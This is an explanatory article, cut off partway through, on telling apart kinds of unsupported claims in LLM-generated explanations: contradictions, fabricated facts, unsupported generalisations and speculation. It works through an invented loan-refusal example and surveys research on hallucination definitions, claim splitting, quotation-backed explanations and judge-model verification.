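# Kinds of unsupported claims in LLM-generated explanations and how to tell them apart

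## Explanations, evidence and the four kinds of unsupported claim

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words come next. Organisations use these models to explain why a bank refused a loan, why a patient's symptoms point to one disease, why a rumour is false, or what a series of sensor readings means. The explanations are usually fluent, but only some of their statements are supported by the evidence the model was given, and readers cannot tell which ones from the way they sound.

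Some unsupported statements contradict the evidence. Others add invented facts, apply a general pattern to a case it may not fit, or guess at causes and motives. Readers need a different check to find each kind, and a fix for one, such as deleting an invented study, does little for another.

The *supplied input* is everything the model received to write the explanation, such as a record, a document or a table. The *case evidence* is the part of that input about the particular person, event or study. An *outside source* is anything beyond the supplied input that someone can use to check a claim. A *claim* is a single statement that can have support or lack it, including its hedges (weakening words such as "may" or "suggests") and any limits on its scope. A claim is *supported* when it appears in the evidence or follows from it by a step the reader can inspect.

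### A refused loan

Take an invented case. Someone asks a lender for €9,000, to repay over 48 months. The applicant's record shows no late payments in the past 36 months, and its savings field is blank. The lender's scoring system refuses the application. With the refusal comes an attribution table, a list of how far each input feature pushed the system towards or away from its decision. (Such tables often consist of SHAP values, which divide a score among the features that went into it.) In this table the length of the loan counted most against the applicant, and payment history counted in the applicant's favour. A language model receives the record, the decision and the table, and writes six sentences:

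- (A) The 48-month term counted most against you.
- (B) Your late payments also counted against you.
- (C) A 2024 central bank study found that such loans default twice as often.
- (D) People who choose long terms manage money badly, so you are a poor risk.
- (E) You may be planning to borrow elsewhere.
- (F) Your low savings were a concern.

Sentence A is supported because anyone with the table can read it there. Sentences B to E show the four kinds of unsupported claim, in order. Sentence F, which reports a blank field as a low figure, is a hard case to be settled after the four kinds are defined.

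A *contradiction of the input* is a claim that cannot be true together with something the input states. Sentence B is one because, in the table, payment history counted in the applicant's favour. The sentence would still contradict the table even if the applicant had paid late four years ago, before the record begins.

A *fabricated fact* is a specific detail (a source, an event, a number, a quotation or something about the case) that has no basis in the input or any outside source. Sentence C is a fabricated fact, assuming that no such study exists. If the central bank had published a real study with a different result, sentence C would be a *mistaken fact*, which is a claim about a real thing that an outside source shows to be wrong.

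An *unsupported generalisation* is a claim broader than its evidence, or a general pattern that the writer applies to a case without evidence that the case fits it. Sentence D is an example of both, because the writer judges everyone who picks a long term and then applies that judgement to one applicant whose record, as far as it goes, suggests the opposite.

*Speculation* is a claim about a cause, motive, mechanism or outcome that the evidence allows but does not establish. Sentence E is speculation because the file contains no evidence for or against it. The word "may" makes the sentence more tentative but adds no evidence.

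### Support and truth

If the applicant really had been planning to borrow from a second lender, what sentence E suggests would be true but still a guess, because the model was given no information about the applicant's plans. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that a statement can be correct even when the context the model should have relied on doesn't support it.

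In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) made an early measurement of how often this happens in news summaries. They took 800 summaries by BART, a leading summarisation model of the time, and checked the 2,838 names, dates, numbers and other entities in them against the articles. One summary referred to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article had only "Mr Juncker". The added title and first name were both correct. Of the entities that did not come from the articles, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm.

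A year earlier, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, found that over 90% of the unsupported additions in summaries of articles from the same BBC collection were wrong, a much higher share than Cao and colleagues found. They counted stretches of text where Cao and colleagues counted entities, and most of their systems lacked general pretraining on large text collections; the ones that had it added the highest share of true material. All of these systems are long obsolete, so neither figure is much evidence about current models. The gap between the figures is still a reason not to read "unsupported" as either "false" or "probably fine".

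A claim can also be supported but false. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers "Paris". That answer is true but contradicts the document, which would have supported the false answer "Mars". Similarly, if the lender's database had lost the record of a late payment, an explanation that credited the applicant with a clean payment history would be supported but false.

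Two separate questions therefore apply to every claim, and at least one recent benchmark asks both. Perez (2026), in *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, gives models a brief of computed figures about a neighbourhood, has them describe the place, and labels each claim once for its source and once for its correctness. Perez illustrates the scheme with a made-up passage about central Paris:

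| Claim in the passage | What the brief contains | Perez's label |
|---|---|---|
| 8,440 residents | The same figure | True to the brief |
| Over 90 restaurants | 79 restaurants | False to the brief |
| A lively corner of the Marais | No neighbourhood name, though the name is right | Recall (correct outside knowledge) |
| Three metro stations | Nothing about transit | Hallucination |

The model made two different errors: it misread the restaurant figure it was given, and it supplied a metro station figure it was not given. The Marais claim is correct, but the brief does not support it.

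Whether a true but unsupported claim does harm depends on the task. Cao and colleagues argue that Juncker's title helps the reader of a summary, and Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, report that tolerance for unsupported content is very low in summarisation and in writing text from data tables, but higher in open conversation, where a system also has to keep the user engaged. Tolerance should also be very low in a loan explanation, because the applicant wants to know what led to this decision, and a true remark about lending in general or a lucky guess about the applicant's plans does not explain it.

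### Intrinsic and extrinsic, faithful and factual

Researchers usually call unsupported output *hallucination*, and they classify it with two pairs of terms. Later surveys build on the definitions given by Ji and colleagues. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source, as when an article dates the approval of the first Ebola vaccine to 2019 and the summary gives 2021. An *extrinsic* hallucination is a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when the summary of an article on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has started clinical trials, which the article never mentions. Ji and colleagues stress that extrinsic additions are not always wrong. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, keep both the distinction and this caveat. In their example, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she "completed the manuscript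 in 1797", which may well be accurate but does not appear in the reference text.

In the other pair of terms, *faithfulness* is consistency with the source the model received, and *factuality* is agreement with real-world facts. Juncker's title, for example, was factual but unfaithful.

By these definitions, sentence B is intrinsic, and C, D and E are extrinsic. All four are unfaithful. Checking factuality catches B and C, but it works less well on D and hardly at all on E, because "you may be planning to borrow elsewhere" is difficult to prove wrong even if the applicant has no such plan.

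In *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024) reworked the scheme for general-purpose models and came closer to having a category that fits sentence D. Under factuality, they distinguish contradictions of known facts from *factual fabrication*, which they split into unverifiable claims and *overclaims*. Their example of an unverifiable claim is that the building of the Eiffel Tower wiped out the "Parisian tiger", an animal that never existed. They define an overclaim as a claim that lacks universal validity because of subjective bias, such as the claim that people widely recognise the tower as the start of the global green architecture movement. This is close to generalisation, but it is defined by a lack of consensus rather than by how far a claim goes beyond its evidence. Speculation has no category of its own, so sentence E would have to be classed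 as an unverifiable claim.

The definitions of the two terms have also changed. Maynez and colleagues distinguished intrinsic from extrinsic by where the material came from. They classed a summary's description of Sadiq Khan as a "former London mayor" as intrinsic because it wrongly combined words already in the article, although the article neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. The same phrase would be extrinsic under Ji and colleagues' wording. Bang and colleagues use "intrinsic" for whatever the input contradicts or does not support, and "extrinsic" for whatever is inconsistent with the model's training data. On this view, a model whose training ended in September 2023 and which names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host is out of date, not hallucinating. Agnimo and colleagues follow them and use "intrinsic" for anything the supplied context does not support, so the term now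 covers four sentences of the loan explanation instead of one.

| Sentence | Kind | Ji and colleagues | Agnimo and colleagues | Closest class in Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Contradiction of the input | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | Faithfulness: context inconsistency |
| C | Fabricated fact | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Factuality: fabrication, unverifiable |
| D | Unsupported generalisation | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Factuality: fabrication, overclaim |
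| E | Speculation | Extrinsic | Intrinsic | Factuality: fabrication, unverifiable |

Neither pair, in any of these versions, separates D from E, and the difference matters in practice because the two sentences need different evidence. Sentence D would need figures on how borrowers with long terms handle money, and evidence that this applicant resembles them. Sentence E is about one person's intentions, so population figures would not support it, but a second loan application on file might. A reader told only that both sentences are extrinsic knows that they are missing from the input, but not what evidence to look for.

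Some working tools also merge different kinds of unsupported claim. *RankJudge* (2026) includes a prompt for a judge model, a language model that labels another model's claims. The prompt counts paraphrases and reasonable inferences as grounded but puts "unsupported extrapolation" and "invented details" under a single negative label, so sentences C and D would get the same label. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, uses a prompt that separates fabrication from "unsupported extension", though its examples don't include speculation.

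### Faithful to what?

"Faithfulness" has a second meaning in research on explanations, and it is easy to confuse with the first. There, a faithful explanation accurately reflects the reasoning by which a model reached its output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) distinguishes this from plausibility, since an explanation can be coherent and persuasive without reflecting the computations that produced the answer. Nobody can observe those computations directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes one for models that explain their own answers. An observer tries to predict the model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation, and a faithful explanation should improve the predictions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) questions both the faithfulness of such self-explanations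 and the existing tests, partly because the same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next.

In the loan case, the language model is explaining a decision that another system made. Sentence A is faithful to the input because it agrees with the attribution table. But comparing the explanation with the table cannot show whether the table describes the scoring system well.

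### The dispute over "hallucination"

Researchers disagree about the word "hallucination" even more than about its subdivisions. It came from psychology, where it means perceiving something that is not there. According to Ji and colleagues, it first entered computing with a favourable sense, for image systems that usefully filled in missing detail. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a search of fourteen bibliographic databases that found no consistent usage. It also cites a philosophical objection to the metaphor, which is that a language model does not misperceive anything but produces text without regard to whether it is true.

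In their review *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim, Gal and colleagues measured how much researchers disagree about the definition of "hallucination". They collected 91 papers on text models with that word in the title, from five leading machine learning and language processing conferences between 2021 and 2025, and sorted them by definition. In 40% of the papers, a hallucination is any factual error, however confident or tentative the wording. In 35%, it is a confident or plausible error. In another 21%, it is output unfaithful to the supplied context, and in 4%, it is output that contradicts itself within one response.

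These shares are probably rough, because the definitions are hard to pin down even for specialists. The review classifies *HalluLens*, a paper devoted to defining hallucination, under "any factual error", although Bang and colleagues argue at length that a factual error is not in itself a hallucination.

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of hallucination papers. Of these, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, and four reported having done so in their own work. The review proposes reserving the word "hallucination" for confident errors, then rephrasing the question about ten times. If any phrasing produces the right answer, the model had the knowledge and misapplied it; if none does, the knowledge is probably missing or inaccessible. This works for trivia questions, on which they tested it, because each has a known answer. A claim such as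 "people who choose long terms manage money badly" has no known answer to check it against. The proposal also concerns why a model went wrong, whereas a loan applicant has only the text and perhaps the file.

The four definitions give four different results for sentences A to E of the loan explanation. A researcher who counts unfaithful output finds four hallucinations, B to E. One who counts any factual error finds B and C for certain, D if someone can show it to be false, and E only by disregarding the word "may". One who counts confident errors excludes E, whatever the applicant was planning. One who looks for contradictions within a single response finds no hallucinations, because the five sentences are consistent with each other.

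## Gathering the evidence and splitting an explanation into claims

Before labelling anything in the loan explanation, a checker has to decide what counts as evidence and split the sentences into single claims. The checker then has to note which passage, if any, supports each claim and how.

### Fixing the evidence

Checking an explanation starts with the exact input the model received. In the loan case, that means the application, the payment record, the decision, the attribution table and any instructions that came with them. A saved copy is safer than a new database lookup. If the lender has since corrected the record, a reviewer using the new version will judge the explanation against facts that weren't in the model's input.

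Blank fields, such as the applicant's savings, belong in the copy too, because a blank doesn't mean zero. A checker who leaves them out can't tell later whether the model misread a number or filled in a blank. The same goes for limits of coverage, such as the 36-month span of the payment record.

It also helps to note what each item is evidence of. The attribution table supports sentence A, which is about the scoring system, but not "people with 48-month loans default more often", which is about borrowers. *FindLink* (2026), a method for assessing possible connections between scientific findings, similarly records whether each statement from a paper is an observation or a claim by its authors. If the authors propose a mechanism, the paper is good evidence that they proposed it, but the proposal alone does not establish the mechanism. Likewise, if a bank employee had typed "seems short of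 money" into the applicant's file, the note would support only "an employee thought you were short of money".

The checker must also decide whether to allow outside sources. *EvoTrustRAG* (2026), a system that answers questions from retrieved documents, evaluates answers with a judge model that uses only the retrieved text to label each claim as supported, contradicted or lacking enough information. Under that rule, sentence C (the central bank study) would be labeled as lacking enough information whether or not the study exists. The rule is easy to apply consistently, but it cannot distinguish an invented study from a real one missing from the file.

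For a loan explanation, it makes more sense to choose the evidence by the type of claim. The checker should check claims about the applicant and the decision against the file alone, because nothing outside it went into the explanation. For claims about the wider world, such as what a study found or how borrowers behave, the checker can look in the file first and then outside it, and record the two results separately, as Perez did with the Paris passage.

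### Splitting the text into claims

Sentence D reads: "People who choose long terms manage money badly, so you are a poor risk." It contains three claims:

- (D1) People who choose long terms manage money badly.
- (D2) You are a poor risk.
- (D3) You are a poor risk *because* people who choose long terms manage money badly.

Each of these claims can fail separately. A survey of borrowers might support D1, and D2 might be true because of large debts elsewhere. Even if both were true, D3 could still be false, since the applicant's risk might have nothing to do with the length of the loan. Someone who only checks the two halves of the sentence on either side of "so" never tests the link between them, which is what makes the sentence an explanation.

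Automatic splitting tools can lose the causal link in this way. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) describes a tool that reduces sentences to single assertions for fact-checking. It flags any claim that contains an adverbial clause, such as a "because" clause, and then splits the claim there. That suits a fact-checker who wants to look up both halves, but it works poorly for explanations. The rules in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on financial requests, work better here. Each claim holds exactly one value, event, source attribution or causal assertion, so a causal assertion becomes a separate claim. Numbers keep any unit, currency and period, and each claim points to the shortest stretch of the answer that states it, so a reviewer can go back to the original wording.

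Putting source attributions on a separate line helps with sentence C, because "a 2024 central bank study reported this" and "such loans default twice as often" are different claims. The second could be true even if the study doesn't exist.

Splitting should also preserve hedges. The splitting prompt in *EvoTrustRAG* preserves dates, quantities and negation but leaves out hedges. Under that rule, sentence E would become "You are planning to borrow elsewhere", which is a much stronger claim than the model made. Dropping a quantifier causes a similar problem, because a claim about "some people who choose long terms" needs very different evidence from one about "people who choose long terms".

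*AgenticFinBench* has a different drawback for this purpose, because it excludes predictions and opinions. This is reasonable for checking financial facts, but it might leave sentence E or D2 off the list of claims. Anyone looking for speculation has to keep predictions and opinions on the list.

A language model may also correct mistakes while splitting the explanation. If it rewrote sentence B as "Your payment history was also a factor", the contradiction with the attribution table would disappear before anyone looked for it. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) guards against this by telling the model to copy each claim as it stands, even if it seems implausible or contradicts another claim.

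### How finely to cut

Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) uses the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban". This divides easily into one claim per state, but it could be split further into "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". The *EvoTrustRAG* prompt offers a practical rule, which is to split joined statements when the parts could receive different labels. If one passage settles the whole claim, it doesn't need to be split further.

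Claims that are too small lose their context. In another of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a podcast host's free-market views clash with John Smith's support for government regulations in an episode about electric vehicles. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but a search might turn up his opposition to healthcare regulation, and the checker would then reject an accurate sentence.

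Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, measured how often this happens. Four annotators examined 451 claims that SAFE, an earlier splitting method, had extracted from answers by two language models. They found 12.68% of the claims incomplete, and about half of those were missing a condition. For example, one answer predicted that gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, but the extracted claim left out the condition. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 temporal or causal links per answer.

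When a claim is too large, a checker can miss an unsupported part of it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a summary can get every name right and still be unsupported because it adds a plausible cause to a real event. Suppose the loan explanation had read "The 48-month term, which strains most household budgets, counted most against you." A checker who found support for the main clause in the attribution table might approve the whole sentence, even though the remark about household budgets has no source.

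Even careful splitting can make the final verdict less accurate. In *The Warrant Gap*, Dey and Collomosse (2026) had small language models fill fixed slots (who, what, when, where, why, how) for each claim and look for evidence slot by slot. On FEVER, a collection of short factual claims, the accuracy of one model, Gemma2-9B, fell from 88.7% to 61.1%, then rose to 78.7% when the evidence was checked again against the full claim. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where slot-filling lowered accuracy, this second check recovered about half of the loss. One danger they describe is a patchwork, in which each document supports one part of a claim but the documents don't describe the same event. It is therefore worth checking the whole sentence against the evidence after checking its parts.

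The models in that experiment had at most nine billion parameters, so the size of the loss may not carry over to stronger ones. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) used much larger models and a gentler kind of splitting. Its method keeps a core claim, such as "France has a population of 64.5 million", and attaches the year and the exclusion of overseas departments as separate qualifiers, so a wrong year counts against only that qualifier. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, its scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9. But on short claims that came with their evidence, the same models did better without splitting. The largest model tested on this task had an overall F1 score, which balances missed claims against false alarms, of 86.2 without splitting and 85.9 with it. A smaller model scored 87.6 without splitting and 83.5 with it. Splitting is worth doing on long or compound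 sentences, but not on short sentences that make one claim.

Metropolitansky and Larson built a splitting method, Claimify, around the problem of context. A language model first selects the parts of each sentence that someone could verify. It then looks for ambiguity and drops the sentence if readers would probably not agree on what it means. Finally, it writes out the claims, with any context it had to infer in square brackets. They ran Claimify and three earlier methods on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, using GPT-4o throughout:

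| Method | Claims that follow from the original text | Pieces of information correctly kept or left out | Claims where missing context did no harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.9% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 64.7% | 78.3% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 74.6% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 76.9% | 78.4% |

For the last column, they wrote a fuller version of each claim, searched Google for evidence on both versions and compared the verdicts. About a fifth of Claimify's claims failed this test, even though nearly all of them followed from the text. A smaller hand check in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) found a similar pattern. Of 410 extracted claims, only one misstated the original answer, but 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Lost context is now a bigger problem in claim splitting than misquotation.

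Claimify scores high in the middle column partly because it leaves out statements that nobody can verify. This is useful in fact-checking, but in an explanation those statements are likely to include guesses about motives and sweeping judgements, so a checker who uses such a tool should keep a list of what it removes.

### Writing down the support

Each claim should have two things beside it: the passage that supports it, copied word for word, and the step that leads from the passage to the claim. These steps vary. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, gave four commercial AI systems a report on a fictional company, Acme, whose total revenue "reached $847.2 million", and asked for its revenue in the second quarter of 2025. One system repeated the figure, another quoted it with some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over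 $847 million". The fourth paraphrased it as "revenue", which assumes the user meant total revenue. All four answers had support, but some needed more scrutiny than others. If the user had asked whether Acme was doing well, no single passage could have settled the question, because the answer also depends on what counts as doing well.

Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling the kind of support as well as its presence. Applied to the loan file, the kinds they suggest look like this:

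| Kind of support | In the file | Claim | What the reader has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | No late payments in the past 36 months | The record shows "no late payments in the past 36 months" | Only that the copy is exact |
| Paraphrase | The same entry | You have paid on time for three years | That the applicant had payments to make |
| Deduction | €9,000 over 48 months | You would repay an average of €187.50 a month before interest | Arithmetic |
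| Induction | No late payments in the past 36 months | You will probably pay on time next year | That the pattern will continue |
| Support resting on an assumption | A 48-month term | You asked for a long loan | That 48 months is long for such a loan |

The paraphrase is less safe than the quotation, because someone with no bills would also have no late payments. This classification is a proposal, and Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether annotators can reliably tell the kinds apart. They also warn that almost any inference can be described as resting on an unstated assumption, so a checker could never list them all. The checker only needs to write down the assumptions that a reasonable reader might reject.

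The philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, set out in *The Uses of Argument* (1958), is a standard form for writing the step from evidence to claim. *Layout of Argument (Toulmin)*, from the French research laboratory ICAR, gives his best-known example: Harry was born in Bermuda, so, presumably, Harry is a British subject. The *claim* is that Harry is a British subject, and the *grounds* are that he was born in Bermuda. The *warrant* is the general rule that connects them, that people born in Bermuda are usually British subjects. *Toulmin's Warrants* (2002) quotes him describing warrants as statements that can "act as bridges" between grounds and claim. A warrant may need *backing*, in this case the nationality law of the time. Because the rule has exceptions, the claim also carries a *qualifier*, "presumably".

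In these terms, sentence D looks like this:

- *Claim:* You are a poor risk.
- *Grounds:* You asked to repay over 48 months.
- *Warrant:* People who choose long terms manage money badly.

The sentence leaves out its grounds, which are the only part the file supports. It states the warrant as a fact, without a qualifier, although the file contains no backing for it. The step from managing money badly to being a poor risk for this lender would also need its own warrant. By contrast, sentence A rests on the table entry for loan length, and its warrant is the rule for reading the table.

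Writing down the grounds and the warrant also exposes verdicts that are right for the wrong reason. Dey and Collomosse found that Llama-3.1-8B gave the right verdict 67.4% of the time on one dataset of claims with several retrieved documents each. But when it answered "supported", an automatic check found that the passage it cited established the claim only 29.7% of the time.

For the loan explanation, the finished worksheet would contain these entries:

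| Claim | Relevant passage | Step from passage to claim |
|---|---|---|
| A: The 48-month term counted most against you | Table: loan length counted most against the applicant | Read directly from the table |
| B1: You made late payments | None in the past 36 months | None; the record has no earlier entries |
| B2: They counted against you | Table: payment history counted in the applicant's favour | None; the table shows the opposite |
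| C1: A 2024 central bank study reported a finding on such loans | None | None |
| C2: Such loans default twice as often | None | None |
| D1: People who choose long terms manage money badly | None | None |
| D2: You are a poor risk | The system refused the application | Assumes that the system refuses only poor risks |
| D3: D1 is the reason for D2 | A 48-month term | Needs D1, and evidence that this applicant fits it |
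| E: You may be planning to borrow elsewhere | None | None |
| F: Your low savings were a concern | Savings field blank | None; the file contains no figure |

The worksheet does not yet assign any labels, but it already shows which claims need an outside source and which depend on an assumption.

### Explanations that carry their own quotations

Filling in the middle column is slow, so some designers make the model do it while it writes. A computer can then check whether each quotation exists by matching text. This check is necessary because models don't always copy accurately. *EVis+* (2026), a tool that helps geoscientists develop hypotheses from published research, produced 1,338 passages presented as quotations. Only 24.1% were exact, although 92.7% could be traced to the literature in some form, including paraphrase.

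*EVIGEN* (Li, Burre and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to health records. The system predicts whether a patient will die within a year of leaving hospital, or whether a young child will later be diagnosed with autism or ADHD. The children's records averaged more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), too much for a doctor to reread for every prediction. A trained selector finds the passages that contributed most to the prediction. A language model then describes each factor, giving an exact quotation, the source note's identifier and brief reasoning. Text matching confirms the quotations, and a separate model flags doubtful reasoning.

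Li and colleagues had each explanation list five factors, and it had to pass all 22 checks. Four checks applied to each factor: whether the cited note exists, whether the quotation appears in it, whether the reasoning follows from the quotation, and whether the reasoning adds any facts. Two more covered the overall conclusion. With GPT-4o-mini on the autism records, 17.8% of explanations passed when the model read the whole record, 55.8% when it read passages found by ordinary search, and 68.3% with EviGen. EviGen did better than both alternatives in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and task.

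Even when every quotation was real, an explanation's reasoning could be unsound. Among EviGen's explanations of ADHD predictions that contained only real quotations, 99.8% of those written by Qwen3-32B passed the reasoning checks, compared with 38.0% of those written by Llama-3.1-8B. In one example from the paper, the quoted note describes a boy as an "ex-32 weeker", meaning he was born at 32 weeks. The reasoning adds that very preterm birth raises the risk of ADHD by altering white matter development in the brain. The quotation shows that the boy was born early, but the claimed mechanism needs a medical source.

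Seven medical students rated EviGen's explanations 3.49 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.34 for ordinary model explanations, and six of them preferred EviGen. But they couldn't see the patients' records, so they had to assume the quotations were real.

A test with newer models shows the same gap on a larger scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen language models 222 invented clinical questions, along with relevant sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. The models had to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Text matching confirmed the quotations, and a judge model, which agreed closely with two human annotators on a sample, decided whether they supported the claims. Five of the models illustrate the range:

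| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Claims fully supported after a search of the sections supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| gpt-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| kimi-k3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Across all fourteen models, about 45% of the claims with a genuine quotation lacked full support from it. Most of these claims had partial support, and direct contradictions were very rare. Roughly 87% of the claims without full support added a detail that the quotation didn't contain. For example, one answer recommended low-dose aspirin to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, "started from 12 weeks' gestation". The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not when to start. Much less often, a claim made a recommendation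 stronger than the guideline did, or extended it to more patients.

This is partly because Zhang and colleagues treated each sentence as one claim, so a single unsupported detail was enough to deny it full support, and longer sentences were fully supported less often. Length does not fully explain the results, since claude-opus-5 scored below gpt-5.4 even on sentences of similar length. An instruction that the quotations must cover every point in the sentence improved most models' results by varying amounts but did not close the gap.

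As the last column of the table shows, a judge model that searched the sections claude-opus-5 had received found the missing support for most of the claims that their quotations had not fully supported. The usual fault was that the quotation was too short. A checker who looked only at the quotations would have called many of those claims unsupported. If a quotation covers only part of a claim, the checker should search the rest of the supplied input for the missing part before labelling the claim.

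## Finding claims that contradict the supplied input

To label a claim a contradiction, the checker has to identify a statement in the supplied input that cannot be true together with it. The checker can test this by trying to describe a situation in which both are true. If there is one, the claim is not a contradiction, although it may still be unsupported.

Sentence B ("Your late payments also counted against you") claims that the applicant paid late and that this counted against them. Only the second claim contradicts the input. The applicant could have paid late before the 36-month record began, but the attribution table shows that payment history did not count against them.

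### Missing information is not a contradiction

A claim can't contradict the input if the input contains nothing about it. The loan file doesn't mention a central bank study, so sentence C is not a contradiction, even if it looks doubtful. A judge model can easily confuse claims that are absent from the input with claims that contradict it, so *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) makes the distinction a hard rule in its verification prompt.

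They had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory. A judge model then checked claims from a sample of the articles against Wikipedia and a list of selected websites. It could label a claim supported, refuted or insufficient, and it could choose "refuted" only if the evidence contained an explicit statement incompatible with the claim. The prompt included three worked examples, shortened here:

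| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| School founded in 1920 | School founded in 1850 | Refuted |
| School founded in 1920 | School located in Paris, offers art programmes | Insufficient |
| Curriculum influenced by the Bauhaus | No mention of the Bauhaus or of influences on the curriculum | Insufficient |

The third example is the easiest to get wrong, because "no mention of the Bauhaus" can be mistaken for a denial. A school can have been influenced by the Bauhaus even if a description of the school doesn't mention it.

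The judge sometimes broke the rule, so Saeed and Razniewski added a program that searched the judge's explanations for phrases such as "does not mention" and changed those verdicts from "refuted" to "insufficient". The program changed 2.3% of the "refuted" verdicts. A human checker also disputed "refuted" more than any other label, agreeing with 82% of a sample of those verdicts based on Wikipedia, compared with 94% of the "insufficient" ones.

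These mistakes matter because missing evidence is much more common than contradiction. In articles by gpt-5-mini on subjects that Wikipedia covers, 1.2% of claims were refuted and 30.5% had insufficient evidence. If the judge had wrongly marked one in ten of the claims with insufficient evidence as refuted, the refuted share would have more than tripled, to about 4.3%.

An explanation can contradict the input by citing something missing from a list, if the input says the list is complete. Suppose the lender's table included a note saying that it showed every feature the scoring system used, and the applicant's postcode was not in the table. The claim "Your postcode counted against you" would then contradict the input. Without the note, the claim would merely lack support.

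Some published examples of contradictions don't pass the test. *LEMON* (2026), a method for detecting errors from a language model's internal attention patterns, treats a sentence about B.B. King as a numerical contradiction. The article credited him with 30 Grammy nominations, and the summary called him "a 15-time Grammy winner". A musician can have 30 nominations and 15 wins, so the summary added a fact that wasn't in the article but didn't contradict it.

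A medical example is harder to settle. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, a panel of judge models flagged a clinical summary that said a patient was starting apixaban, when the patient was switching to it from another blood thinner, fondaparinux. This could mislead a doctor because it omits the earlier treatment and the reason for the change. But a patient who switches to apixaban does start taking it, so the summary contradicts the record only if its wording implies that the patient took no blood thinner before. The paper's contradiction rates, between 10% and 25% depending on the system that wrote the summaries, include subtle inconsistencies like this one, so they are probably higher than a strict test would give.

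### Forms a contradiction can take

The table below gives a version of sentence B for each form, followed by a published example. The first three examples come from one explanation of a student's predicted exam result in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026). The restaurant example comes from *LEMON*, and the hospital example from *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*.

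| Form | Version of sentence B | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong value | "You made two late payments in the past three years" (record: none) | The table gives 4 for how often the student goes out; the explanation gives 5 |
| Reversed direction | "Your late payments also counted against you" (table: payment history in favour) | Weekend drinking counted against the student; the explanation presents it as a help |
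| Wrong order of importance | "Your payment history was the main reason for the refusal" (table: loan length) | The explanation swaps the ranks of going out and past failures |
| Dropped negation | "Your record shows late payments in the past 36 months" (record: no late payments) | A restaurant's record has "outdoor seating: false"; the description offers outdoor seating |
| Wrong time | "You paid late last year" (any late payment is more than 36 months old) | A summary assigns an old test result to the current hospital visit |

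Wrong times are easy to miss because the rest of the claim can be correct. The emergency department summaries also presented long-standing conditions as new complaints, which could lead a doctor to order unnecessary tests. An old result attributed to the current visit could falsely reassure a doctor. Giving the model worked examples greatly reduced both errors but didn't eliminate them.

An explanation can also contradict the input by giving the wrong reason. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated primary care records, one AI summary described a decision to increase a patient's diabetes medication as "due to worsening control". The reason in the record was that the patient had tolerated the lower dose, and the repeat blood test that would have shown worsening control had not yet been done. If the record had given no reason, the same phrase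 would have been speculation rather than a contradiction.

### Comparing explanations with attribution tables

Attribution tables make contradictions relatively easy to count because each feature has a recorded value, direction and rank. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) used such tables in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* to find out how often language models misreport the reasons for a decision, and whether some social groups receive worse explanations than others.

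They used four public datasets: loan applications from 1970s Germany, a survey of private-sector employees in Saudi Arabia, records of Portuguese secondary-school students, and a study of American law students. They trained a scoring system on each dataset, excluding protected attributes such as sex, age and race. They then linked a bad score to an adverse decision: a refused loan, a refused promotion, compulsory remedial classes or a rejected law school application. The loan decision is a natural use of its dataset, but the other three were hypothetical.

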